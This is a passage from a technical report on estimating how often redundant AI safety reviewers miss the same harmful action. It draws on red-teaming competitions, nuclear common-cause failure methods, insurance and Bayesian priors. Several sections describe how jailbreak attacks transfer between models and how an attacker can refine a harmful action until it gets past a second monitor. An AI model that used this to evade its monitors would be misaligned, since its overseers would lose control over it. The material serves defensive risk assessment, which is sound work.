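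Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. Some asymmetry in how attacks transfer between models would arise anyway, because the models fail at such different rates. Suppose that 0.5% of attacks defeat A, 8.5% defeat B and 0.3% defeat both. Then 60% of the attacks that defeat A also defeat B, but only 3.5% of those that defeat B also defeat A.

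For a company that relies on the most resistant model and wants a backup, the relevant range for q under attack is 44% to 81%. This range is based on only 44 attacks, and participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to use on another, which may have inflated transfer rates. But attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so the range may understate how many weaknesses the models share. The participants also knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their success rates as real-world attack frequencies.

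A single attack template can be a common cause of failure across models. In the same competition, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, covering 21 of the 41 test scenarios and nine models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier and larger competition with 22 models, also found that attacks that worked on resistant models tended to work on weaker ones. Attacks transferred often between models from the same provider, whereas the studies of ordinary errors found small provider effects. The paper warns of "a risk of correlated failures across different AI systems."

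Similarity between two models' internal representations helps predict transfer, meaning whether an adversarial prompt that defeats one model also defeats the other. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, gave 10,329 adversarial prompts to 20 open models. They measured similarity by checking whether two models represent the same harmless prompts as close to one another. The more harmful the responses a prompt drew from one model, the more likely it was to defeat a similar one. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers increased both similarity and transfer, so a company that trains its own reviewer on another model's answers may also give it that model's weaknesses.

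Ball and colleagues found that similarity in the wording of two requests only weakly predicted whether an attack made for one would work on the other. A better predictor was how far the attack moved the model's internal activity away from its usual pattern for refusals.

How well an attack transfers between models that process both text and images depends on which components the models share and whether the attacker changes the text or the image. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to text on 16 such models. A single attack could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time on models it was not designed for. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image component made little difference. For changes to images, *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) found notably higher transfer between models with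 similar image components. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), attacks made on one version of CLIP, which matches images with text, succeeded 84% of the time on another version but only 32% on a different model, ALBEF.

Tests that alter a model's internal activity instead of its input are a poor guide to joint failure. Gupta and colleagues consider two networks that compute exactly the same function but represent information differently inside. Any change to the input affects both equally, so they would share every failure in deployment. But if the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first's, an internal change designed for the first has, on average, about √(2/(πH)) times as large an effect on the second, ignoring sign, where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, this is about 1%, so an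 internal test would make the two networks look almost unrelated.

### Worst-case dependence

Perturbation tests vary the input. Another worst-case analysis keeps the measured failure rates fixed and varies the dependence model to find the largest all-fail rate consistent with those measurements.

The problem is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole. Ramachandra and Natarajan credit Hailperin (1965) with writing it as a linear program, in which a sum is maximised or minimised under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of every possible pattern of failures. They must be non-negative, add up to 1, and reproduce each measured rate.

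Suppose that the company adds a third reviewer, C, which works by fixed rules. Each reviewer misses 1,000 harmful actions per million. A and B both miss 500, A and C both miss 100, and B and C both miss 150. If t is the number that all three miss, every other pattern follows from it:

- A and B alone miss 500 − t, A and C alone miss 100 − t, and B and C alone miss 150 − t.
- Only A misses 400 + t, only B misses 350 + t, and only C misses 750 + t.
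- All three catch the remaining 997,750 − t.

None of these numbers can be negative, so t must lie between 0 and 100. C stops 400 of the 500 actions that get past both A and B if t = 100, and all 500 if t = 0. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) notes that such bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is possible.

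In practice, the pair rates are estimates, so the analyst has to use their confidence limits. In a test of 10,000 harmful actions, the expected number of joint misses by A and C is one. If exactly one occurs, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for that pair is about 560 per million, which is too high to guarantee an all-fail rate below 100 per million.

The program also becomes hard to solve for large groups, because n systems have 2ⁿ possible patterns. Even checking whether a set of pair rates is consistent is NP-complete, so nobody knows a generally fast method for it. *On the probability of Boolean functions of events* (2020) describes a smaller program that uses only totals, such as the expected number of failures and the expected number of failing pairs. Its unknowns are the probabilities that exactly 0, 1, 2, ..., n systems fail.

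This version suits separate deployments. If 1,000 firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure in a given month, the chance that 100 or more fail together could be as high as 1 in 100. The maximum occurs if exactly 100 firms fail in one month out of every hundred and none fail in the others. If we knew that failures were independent between every pair of firms, the maximum would fall to about 1 in 10,000. If all the failures were fully independent, the chance would be practically zero.

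### Are the bounds too loose?

A range from 0 to 100 per million may seem too wide to guide a decision. The upper end also requires that A and C never miss the same action unless B misses it too, and an analyst may have no reason to believe that real systems behave this way.

The upper end of the range can still be enough to decide whether to add C. A and B together let through 500 harmful actions per million, and if the measured rates are right, adding C cuts that number at least fivefold. A company that would pay for that reduction does not need a narrower range unless it requires an all-fail rate of 1 in a million.

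The bounds also help choose the next measurement. With only the individual miss rates, the all-fail rate could be as high as 1,000 per million. Measuring A and B together lowers this limit to 500, measuring A and C then lowers it to 100, and measuring B and C lowers it no further. The company would have reached 100 with one measurement if it had started with A and C, so it should start with the pair it expects to share the fewest failures, such as a language model and a rule-based filter.

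After that, the most useful measurement is C's miss rate on actions that both A and B have missed. If C caught all 30 of 30 such actions, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 10%, and the limit on the all-fail rate would fall to about 50 per million. Random testing would need about 60,000 harmful actions to produce 30 such actions. A stress campaign could find them sooner, but the testers would have to reweight the results.

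Another way to narrow the range is to allow only certain dependence models. *Asymptotic independence in more than two dimensions* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2025) analyses a Marshall–Olkin model, in which separate shocks strike each system and every combination of systems. If all the shocks are equally frequent and each system fails with probability p, any two systems fail together with probability p^1.5, and three all fail with probability p^1.75. For three reviewers that each miss 1 action in 1,000, these rates are 32 and 5.6 per million. The linear program would allow an all-fail rate of up to 32 per million from the same pair data. The lower figure of 5.6 comes entirely from the assumption about shocks, and Das and Fasen-Hartmann warn that the wrong assumption about joint extremes can make risk estimates too low or too high.

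## Can failure correlations be borrowed from other fields?

A company whose reviewers have never failed together could borrow an estimate of q from a field that has recorded more joint failures. Nuclear engineers routinely use ratios calculated from many plants when a plant has too few failures of its own. But these ratios describe pumps, valves and generators, and the proposals to borrow data for AI do not yet include estimates of q. The few AI measurements available suggest that no single borrowed value would suit every pair of systems.

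### Beta factors and alpha factors

Nuclear plants rely on redundant equipment, such as two pumps that can each supply cooling water. The beta factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the mid-1970s, divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those from a common cause that disables the whole group. If these have probabilities Q₁ and Q_c, the beta factor is the common-cause share:

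β = Q_c / (Q₁ + Q_c).

For rare failures, β is almost the same as q, because independent failures seldom coincide. If β were 0.1 for the two AI reviewers, which each miss 1 harmful action in 1,000, a common cause would make them both miss 1 harmful action in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.001). That is 100 times the rate expected if they failed independently. A test of 10,000 actions would have a 37% chance of containing no joint miss, so the original test does not rule out a β of 0.1.

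Like Chen's common-shock model, the beta factor model assumes that every common cause defeats the whole group. The alpha factor model relaxes this assumption. If n_k is the number of failure events in which exactly k of m components fail, then

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m).

For a pair, each joint event counts as a failure of both components, so q = 2α₂/(α₁ + 2α₂). If A and B each miss ten actions and have one of those misses in common, there are 19 distinct events, so α₂ is 1/19 and q is again 0.1.

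With three reviewers, the all-fail rate is each one's miss rate multiplied by 3α₃/(α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃). Suppose that of 100 actions that get past at least one reviewer, 90 get past exactly one, eight get past exactly two and two get past all three. Then when a given reviewer misses an action, the other two both miss it 5.4% of the time. If each reviewer misses 1 in 1,000 actions, about 54 actions per million get past all three. Alpha factors can determine this rate only because they include a count of triple failures, which pair statistics lack.

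*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current estimates for US nuclear plants. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.0107. The next table converts this value and three cause-specific ones to q, then applies each q to reviewers that miss 1 action in 1,000.

| Cause of the pump failures | α₂ | q | Joint misses per million harmful actions |
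|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 0.0107 | 0.021 | 21 |
| Design | 0.0152 | 0.030 | 30 |
| Human error | 0.0194 | 0.038 | 38 |
| Environment, such as debris or heat | 0.0347 | 0.067 | 67 |

All these values are below 0.1, and the overall figure is about a fifth of that. (Analysts who assume that plants test their pumps at staggered times use α₂, which is about half of q, as the conditional rate.) A beta factor of 0.1 is therefore cautious for these pumps, but that doesn't show it is cautious for AI reviewers.

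### Impact vectors

Few plants have enough joint failures to calculate their own alpha factors, so Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of events from all US commercial reactors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Analysts adapt each event to the plant they are studying with an impact vector, which lists the probabilities that the event disabled exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on components. The NRC's guidelines NUREG/CR-5485 describe the method. If one pump failed and inspectors found the same damaged part in the second, they might judge that the second had a 10% chance of failing too. The vector would then be (0, 0.9, 0.1), adding 0.9 to n₁ and 0.1 to n₂. Near-failures therefore contribute to the estimate without a continuous risk score.

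The method could work for AI incidents too. Suppose that a disguised action got past two of another company's three reviewers, and an analyst wants to know what this implies for A and B:

1. The original vector is (0, 0, 1, 0), because exactly two of the three reviewers failed.
2. To convert it to a pair, the analyst imagines removing one reviewer at random. Both remaining reviewers are ones that failed with probability 1/3, and only one of them is with probability 2/3. The vector becomes (0, 2/3, 1/3).
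3. The analyst judges that the same disguise has a 50% chance of being relevant to A and B. This halves the last two entries, and the vector becomes (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).
4. The event adds 1/3 to n₁ and 1/6 to n₂, and the analyst repeats the process for every other incident.

Converting an event to a larger group requires an extra assumption. If two of two reviewers failed, the record doesn't show whether a third would have failed too. The analyst has to assume a probability for that, and the all-fail rate for the larger group depends directly on it.

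The judgement in the third step also has a large effect. If the analyst thought the disguise had only a 5% chance of being relevant, the event would add 1/60 to n₂ instead of 1/6. Nuclear analysts can base this judgement on the two plants' layout, maintenance and water supply, but a company comparing its reviewers with someone else's would often not know what data the other models were trained on.

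### How well do values transfer between nuclear plants?

Later data do not support treating beta factors as varying little between types of component, as NUREG/CR-5485 did. Little variation would have made them easy to borrow. Before adding the failure records for each kind of equipment, Ma and colleagues compared starting values for five component types with a generic value for all of them. The alpha factors for pumps and generators were 40–70% below the generic value, while those for valves were 20–100% above it. Those for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, were two to three times the generic value. A strainer's alpha factor was at least three times a pump's, even though both came from the same industry and the same database. Idaho National Laboratory now prefers the component-specific values and plans to use them in its next update.

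The differences usually shrank once the analysts added each component's own failure records. But such records have become rarer, with 164 common-cause events in the database from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Only two of the 13 were complete failures of a whole group. Ma and colleagues warn that analysts may need a new method if the decline continues.

For some equipment, the estimate is already almost entirely borrowed. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports that only five US plants of one reactor type have two or more turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps. From 2006 to 2020, these pumps had no common-cause failures and at most one independent failure for each way of failing. The resulting alpha factors are equal or close to their starting values, so they contain almost no information about these particular pumps.

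An earlier version of the same estimates also included plants with a single turbine-driven pump. Such a plant can't have a joint failure of two pumps, so its failures add to n₁ but never to n₂, which tends to make α₂ too low. Ma and Kvarfordt removed these plants. An AI incident database would need the same correction, because a company with one reviewer can't have joint misses.

Even applying an estimate from one reactor to another is uncertain. The database counts failures within a single reactor unit, but some risk models also apply the results to equipment shared across units at the same site. Ma and colleagues report concern that this overstates the risk, because equipment in different units is probably less closely linked. In guidance on the same problem, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that an overestimate could affect regulatory decisions. Idaho National Laboratory plans a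 limited study of failures across units.

### Lookalike distributions

Proposals to borrow data for AI are much less developed. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests describing an AI system with a distribution from a comparable process until enough AI data exist. A warehouse that plans to install AI-controlled robots, for example, could start with the known picking times of conventional machines and add a small probability ε of extreme failure:

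F_AI(t) = (1 − ε)F_known(t) + εF_extreme(t).

Each F gives the probability that a task takes no longer than t. The extreme part has a heavy tail, and experts choose both its shape and ε. In Perrier's other version, the analyst starts with the old system's distribution unchanged, updates it as AI data arrive, and replaces it if it no longer fits.

Perrier demonstrates the approach on an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them. AI replaces either the picking stage or all three. In one simulation, a Gaussian copula links the stages. In the other, a Markov chain moves the business between normal operation, minor failure and major failure, with the chance of each move depending on the current state. For each scenario, the table shows the total loss exceeded 5% of the time and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The two simulations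 use different scales, so figures can be compared only within the same simulation.

| Scenario | Copula: exceeded 5% of the time | Copula: average of worst 5% | Markov chain: exceeded 5% of the time | Markov chain: average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42.8 | 50.5 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| AI picking only | 37.8 | 44.8 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| AI in all three stages | 30.6 | 63.1 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

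Using AI throughout lowers the loss that is exceeded 5% of the time by 29% in the copula simulation, but raises it by 82% in the Markov simulation. Perrier concludes that AI may improve typical results while making rare failures worse, but this follows from assumptions built into the simulations. All the parameters are hypothetical, and some do not fit their description. For example, the "extreme" forecasting errors average 3.7 percentage points, while the AI forecaster's ordinary errors average about 8 in size.

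For joint failures, the greater limitation is that Perrier borrows a distribution for each stage separately and assumes how the stages depend on each other. Even if the lookalikes describe each stage well, they do not show how often two stages fail together.

One could apply the mixture idea to the dependence itself. Suppose that a share w of A's misses comes from causes peculiar to AI that always defeat B too, while the rest behave like pump failures, with a q of 0.021. Then

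q = (1 − w) × 0.021 + w.

If w is 10%, q is about 0.12, and more than four fifths of it comes from the AI-specific causes. The borrowed value contributes more than these causes only if w is below about 2%, and we can't tell from nuclear data whether w is that low.

### Outages, cyber incidents and insurance

For separate deployments, records of shared computer failures look more relevant than records of pumps. Gomes (2026) proposes using them in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* to estimate how often many users of an AI subscription will incur high costs at once. This could happen, for example, after a model update that makes every task use more computing, or during an attack that spreads through the tools AI agents use. Because no adequate record of such events exists, Gomes writes that calibration from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents or faulty model updates "is the only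 path."

Gomes does not carry out this calibration, and the main simulations treat users as independent. In one of them, 10,000 subscribers cost the provider an average of about $300,000 a week, and the total exceeds $310,000 in about 1% of weeks. If each pair of users had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total would be √(1 + 9,999 × 0.01), or about 10, times as large. The provider would then need a reserve of roughly $100,000 above the average cost instead of $10,000, so the correlation is one of the most important numbers in the calculation, but nobody has estimated it.

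The claim that borrowing from other fields is the only path is also too strong. Faulty model updates are AI events, so a provider could learn from its own records of them. Joint failures common enough to count in tests are another source of evidence. Gomes is more convincing on methods. Insurers already model cyber incidents that strike many firms at once, and the same mathematics could describe AI incidents even if the numbers had to change.

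Insurers can also limit their exposure to joint failures without estimating how often they occur. They add up the limits of all the policies that a single event could affect, a total known as accumulated exposure. If 600 policyholders with limits of $1 million each relied on the same AI provider, one failure at that provider could cost the insurer up to $600 million. The insurer could then cap the number of such policies or lower their limits.

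*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the few companies that supply most AI models. It uses public documents to compare 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. None of the products covered the combined loss if a provider's failure led many policyholders to claim at once. Munich Re, which has insured AI performance since 2018, appears to manage this danger by limiting each guarantee, charging by usage and requiring regular reports.

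Leung and colleagues argue that a provider's failure differs from a storm or a power cut. A storm begins outside the insured businesses, and insurers can relate its losses to physical measurements such as wind speed. A faulty model update has no comparable scale of severity. They consider a compromised software supplier the closest parallel, as in the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, whose network-management software many organisations used.

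Accumulated exposure is based on the assumption that every customer of a failed model would face a possible claim at the same time. That assumption is reasonable for a complete outage but too pessimistic for many other failures. If an update made a model worse only at legal questions, customers who used it for other work might lose nothing, so accumulated exposure is an upper limit on the loss rather than a forecast.

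The insurers' products are also no guide to how often failures occur. Leung and colleagues found no published claims data for AI insurance. In a companion study they describe, none of the 3,054 reported AI incidents involved gradual decline in a model's performance, although seven products covered it. Only three products covered fraud with faked audio or video, the most frequent recent type of incident. Providers' status pages and reports on past outages offer some evidence about frequency, but Leung and colleagues consider the record sparse.

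### When is a borrowed value justified?

A failure correlation from one field can be used in another if the failures have similar causes, "failure" means the same thing in both fields, and the systems had comparable opportunities to fail.

The average q in Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs was about 1.8%, close to the 2.1% for pumps. This does not show that the causes were similar. The programs failed together because of gaps in the programmers' knowledge, which have little in common with worn parts or debris, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

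Analysts can reduce this problem by borrowing values for each cause separately. Ma and colleagues write the overall alpha factor as a weighted average,

α_k = Σ γ_i α_{k,i},

where γ_i is the share of failure events due to cause i, and α_{k,i} is the alpha factor for that cause. An AI company could set the weight for wear to zero and put all of it on design errors, for which the pump data give a q of 0.03. Even this would be hard to defend for two copies of the same model. Identical pumps differ in wear and manufacture, so a design fault may disable one before the other. Identical copies of a model have exactly the same design faults, and apart from random variation in their answers, they will fail on the same inputs.

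Differences in what counts as a failure can hide whole categories of risk. Ma and colleagues separate two kinds of common-cause failure in digital control systems. The first is the same fault in several redundant channels, which resembles a blind spot shared by two AI reviewers. The second is one digital failure that disables several pieces of equipment, which resembles an outage at a provider that both reviewers use. They argue that analysts should model the second kind explicitly instead of including it in an alpha factor. If a shared provider failed on 1 in 10,000 requests and the company let actions through whenever a verdict was missing, the outages would add 100 joint misses per million, which the pump value of 21 per million would leave out. Idaho National Laboratory has been studying digital failures since 2024 but had not reported estimates by July 2026.

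To compare opportunities to fail, an analyst needs the single failures as well as the joint ones. Suppose A and B have had 20 single misses and no joint ones. Adding the adapted incident from the other company would give a q of about 0.016. But if the other company's reviewers had 2,000 single misses that it never reported, including them would make q about a hundred times smaller. News reports and incident databases rarely include single misses.

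AI systems also change faster than nuclear equipment. The US nuclear estimates use a 15-year period. A company that replaced its reviewers twice a year would go through 30 versions of each in that time. A plant can repair one pump without touching the other, but an AI provider can update every copy of a model within minutes. A faulty update could make thousands of deployments fail together, even if they had behaved independently the day before.

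Attackers make the comparison harder still. Someone who gets a harmful action past A can keep changing it until it gets past B too, which raises q without any change in the reviewers. Nuclear data, which cover failures such as pumps blocked by debris, contain no equivalent. Records of cyber attacks do, but the rates in them depend on what the attackers wanted and which defences they faced.

Some of these differences can make the nuclear values too high. Redundant pumps are often identical, whereas a company can combine a language model with a rule-based filter that works completely differently. Bayesian analysts can use a power prior to give borrowed data less weight, but if the company has seen no joint failures, its own data are little help in choosing that weight.

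### Testing a borrowed value on AI systems

Some AI systems fail together often enough to check a borrowed value directly. The analyst uses it to predict their joint failure rate, then compares the prediction with the count. At high failure rates, the prediction has to include coincidences between independent failures. If a and b are the two systems' failure rates, r is their joint failure rate, and π is the probability of a common cause that defeats both, the beta factor model implies

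π = (r − ab) / (1 − a − b + r).

Dividing π by the lower of the two failure rates gives a beta factor for the pair. The next table shows this factor for Yang's tests of safeguards and for the two agents in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*.

| Pair | Joint failure rate predicted with β = 0.1 | Measured rate | β that would match the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus as judges | 2.0% | 5.2% | 0.46 |
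| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Two agents built on the same model | 16% | 36.3% | 0.97 |

A beta factor of 0.1 is far too low for the two judges and for the two agents. It may be too high for the rule layer and Opus, where it predicts about 12 or 13 joint misses in 560 actions and there were seven, although chance could explain the difference. The pump value fits the judges even worse. It predicts about seven joint misses, barely more than the six expected under independence, but there were 29.

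These comparisons cover only three pairs, chosen because their results were available. A proper test would include many pairs, fix the predictions in advance, and compare the borrowed value with a simpler alternative, such as the average beta factor of other, similar AI pairs. If nuclear or cyber data did not improve on that average, there would be no reason to use them.

The systems in the table fail on 10% or more of their inputs, while the two reviewers fail on 0.1%. Testers could narrow this gap by repeating the comparison on easier sets of inputs, with failure rates of 10%, 3% and 1%. At 1%, a test of 10,000 inputs should contain about 11 joint failures if β is 0.1, and about one if the systems fail independently. If β stayed about the same at all three rates, using it at 0.1% would be more reasonable. If it rose or fell steadily, the trend would be more useful for estimating β at 0.1%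 than any single borrowed number.

A similar test is possible for outages. An analyst could use past cloud failures to predict how many AI services will be unavailable in the same hour over the next year, then check the prediction against providers' status pages. Testing predictions of losses would require insurers to publish how many customers claimed after each outage and how many used the service but did not claim.

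## What can Bayesian estimation with informative priors add?

Bayesian estimation combines a company's own few observations with other knowledge about how often systems fail together. It produces an estimate of q even when a test contains no joint failure. But when reviewer A has missed only ten harmful actions, the estimate depends mostly on which earlier evidence the company uses.

### The beta-binomial model

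A Bayesian analyst describes uncertainty about q with a probability distribution. The prior distribution expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the new data, and the posterior distribution expresses what the analyst should believe afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior probability of a value of q ∝ prior probability of that value × probability of the data if q had that value.

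The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and statisticians call the last factor the likelihood. If B misses s of the n actions that A misses, the likelihood is proportional to q^s (1 − q)^(n − s). The usual prior for such data is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). The posterior is then Beta(a + s, b + n − s), with mean

(a + s) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore has the same effect as a + b earlier misses by A, of which B shared a.

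In the test, A missed ten actions and B caught them all, so n is 10 and s is 0. Under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every value of q is equally likely before the test, and the posterior mean is 1/12, or 0.083. An analyst who expects the reviewers to be nearly independent might choose Beta(1, 99), which gives 1/110, or 0.009. Neither prior is neutral, because even the uniform prior implies that B will miss, on average, half of the actions A misses. Beta(1, 99) affects the estimate as much as data on 100 earlier misses by A would, although nobody observed any such misses.

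The counts from Yang's tests of safeguards can replace these invented numbers. Of the 59 harmful actions that Claude Opus missed, Claude Haiku also missed 29, and the rule layer missed seven. Adding these counts to a uniform prior gives Beta(30, 31) for two language models and Beta(8, 53) for a rule layer with a language model.

| Prior | Posterior mean of q | 95% interval | Joint misses per million harmful actions |
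|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.083 | 0.002–0.28 | 83 |
| Near-independence, Beta(1, 99) | 0.009 | 0.0002–0.03 | 9 |
| Two language models | 0.42 | 0.31–0.54 | 420 |
| Rule layer and language model | 0.11 | 0.05–0.20 | 110 |

Every row uses the same test data, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than 40, and the intervals from the two borrowed priors do not overlap. The choice of comparison case affects the estimate far more than the ten observations do, and it matters even within one type of system. For example, Claude Sonnet missed 49 of the 59 actions that Opus missed, so a company that borrowed its prior from that pair would estimate q at 0.70.

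### Discounting borrowed data

Yang's safeguards failed far more often than A and B do, so a company may not want to treat Yang's observations as equal to its own. A power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described in 2000, raises the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power δ between 0 and 1. With simple counts, this means multiplying them by δ. The prior from the two language models becomes Beta(1 + 29δ, 1 + 30δ), and the posterior mean is

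(1 + 29δ) / (12 + 59δ).

At δ = 0.1, the 59 borrowed misses count as 5.9, and the estimate of q falls from 0.42 to 0.22. At δ = 0.01, the estimate is 0.10. For the rule layer and language model, the estimate stays between 0.08 and 0.11 for any discount δ.

The ten misses are only a rough guide to choosing δ. With the two-model prior at full weight, the chance that B would catch all ten is 0.2%. It is 1.6% at δ = 0.1 and 9% if the company ignores the borrowed data. This suggests full weight is wrong. With the rule-layer prior, the corresponding chances are 27%, 21% and 9%, which are too close to favour any value strongly. The analyst has to choose δ mainly by judging how similar the systems, tasks and attackers are.

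### Pooling many pairs

A hierarchical model replaces part of this judgement with data from many pairs of systems. It assumes that each pair has its own q, drawn from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution from all the pairs. The more similar the pairs' values are, the narrower the common distribution is and the more strongly it influences the estimate for a new pair.

In Yang's data, if referrals to a human count as misses, the less accurate judge in each of the six pairs also missed 49% to 87% of the actions that the more accurate judge missed. After a rough allowance for sampling error, a beta distribution with the same mean and spread as these shares is about Beta(10, 6). As a prior, it has the weight of 16 observations instead of 59 and gives A and B a posterior mean of about 0.38. The estimate is fragile because the six pairs contain only four judges, all of whom saw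 the same 560 actions.

The rule layer, by contrast, missed only 11% to 18% of the actions that each judge missed. A model that pooled all ten pairs regardless of type would give an average that describes neither group. Pooling reduces the influence of any single comparison case, but the analyst must still decide which group A and B belong to.

Pooling also affects the joint failure rate through the marginal rates. If A and B have the same unknown miss rate, the probability that both miss an action is higher than the square of the expected rate, even if their failures are independent given that rate. *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (2017) derives the corresponding result for two components that both survive. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult inputs, the joint probability is the variance of the miss rate plus the square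 of its mean. If the analyst's prior for the shared miss rate is Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of 1 in 1,000, the expected joint miss rate is about 2 in a million instead of 1 in a million. The difference shrinks as the tester learns the actual miss rate.

### Expert judgement and the shape of the tail

Experts can supply a prior when no comparable data exist. Stuart Coles and Jonathan Tawn did this for extreme rainfall in their 1996 paper, *A Bayesian Analysis of Extreme Rainfall Data*. They asked a hydrologist about the amounts of rain that would be exceeded with small yearly probabilities, such as 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and about the differences between these amounts. They then converted the answers into a prior for the parameters of an extreme value distribution, so the hydrologist did not have to judge those abstract parameters directly.

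In the same way, an analyst could ask a security expert what share of the harmful actions that get past A would also get past B. Suppose the expert thinks the share is as likely to be above 10% as below it, and sees a one in ten chance that it is above 30%. A Beta(1, 6.6) prior matches both answers closely. Updating it on the ten misses gives q a posterior mean of 0.057. The prior has the weight of fewer than eight observations, so data would soon outweigh it.

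To estimate how q changes as failures become rarer, the analyst needs a prior on the shape of the joint tail rather than on a single value of q. That prior should give positive probability to both asymptotic independence and tail dependence, but many ordinary priors accidentally exclude one of them. A Gaussian copula, for example, fixes λ at zero regardless of the data. A smooth prior for η (the coefficient that describes how quickly joint extremes become rarer) gives zero probability to η = 1, which tail dependence requires.

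The analyst can avoid this by giving each case its own weight. Suppose that, in the earlier near-failure example, the analyst considers η = 0.75 and η = 1 equally likely, then finds five actions in the top 0.5% of both reviewers' scores. The expected count is five under η = 0.75 and ten under η = 1, so the probability of η = 1 falls from 50% to about 18%.

At a miss rate of 1 in a million, η = 0.75 implies 5.4 joint misses per billion actions and η = 1 implies 200. The weighted average is about 40, and nine tenths of it comes from η = 1, the less likely case. For very rare failures, the forecast depends mostly on the probability the analyst assigns to tail dependence.

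### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few analysts can justify every detail of a complete prior. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* considers it impractical to expect one from an assessor of safety-critical software. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks the assessor for only a few beliefs, then finds the prior consistent with them that gives the worst result.

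Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe an early example from *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues. An assessor is 90% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses and has no other beliefs about its failure rate. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 1,000 and 10% at certain failure, so the expected failure rate is about 10%. After a long run without failures, the worst prior puts the 10% at a lower failure rate, because a system certain to fail could not have survived the run. This rate is low enough to be plausible given the run but high enough to raise the estimated failure rate the most.

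Littlewood and Povyakalo extend the method to two redundant systems. The assessor states one number, the doubt d, which is the probability that the systems fail together more often than independent ones would. Let s be the joint failure rate under independence. After N cases without a joint failure, the worst prior puts probability 1 − d at s and d at some higher rate z. The estimated joint failure rate is

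[(1 − d)(1 − s)^N · s + d(1 − z)^N · z] / [(1 − d)(1 − s)^N + d(1 − z)^N],

where z takes the value that makes this as large as possible, up to the lower of the two marginal failure rates. One of their examples has the same marginal rates as A and B, 1 in 1,000 each. With a doubt of 10%, 2,000 cases without a joint failure reduce the estimate from about 100 to 21 per million. The next table applies the formula to the reviewers' test of 10,000 actions.

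| Doubt that failures are no worse than independent | Joint misses per million before the test | After 10,000 actions with no joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 101 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 500 | 29 |
| 90% | 900 | 111 |
| 99% | 990 | 264 |

If the company has little doubt that its systems fail independently, the expected rates of joint failure look far lower than the rule of three's upper bound of 300 per million, although that bound is a 95% limit, not an expected rate. But the company needs a reason for its confidence. Measured pairs of language models have usually failed together much more often than independent systems would, so a doubt of 90% or more seems appropriate for them. A doubt of 50% might be defensible for a language model and a rule-based filter, because Yang found no clear correlation between them.

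Littlewood and Povyakalo think the method may be most useful for challenging other people's claims. If a supplier claims that A and B have a joint miss rate of at most 10 per million, a regulator can use the test results to calculate how small the doubt must be for the formula to support that claim. Here it must be below about 21%, and the supplier must then explain why it should be so low. In private discussions, they found that some engineers readily expressed 90% confidence that two systems fail independently. They consider a belief in exact independence unrealistic, since it is one point on a continuous range, so they ask about "not worse than independence" instead.

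### Automated vehicles and changing versions

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies CBI to automated vehicles. It calculates how many fatality-free miles would justify 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the US in 2013. A standard calculation without prior knowledge requires 275 million miles. CBI requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if that confidence is only 10%.

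The same calculation works for q. Suppose the company is 90% confident that B shares at most 1% of A's misses, and wants to claim that B shares at most 10%. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at q = 0.01 and the rest just above 0.1. After ten unshared misses, confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.96.

The company would end with 72% confidence if it had started with 50%, and with 22% if it had started with 10%. It could never support a claim below 1%, however many clean tests it ran, because nothing in its stated beliefs favors a lower value.

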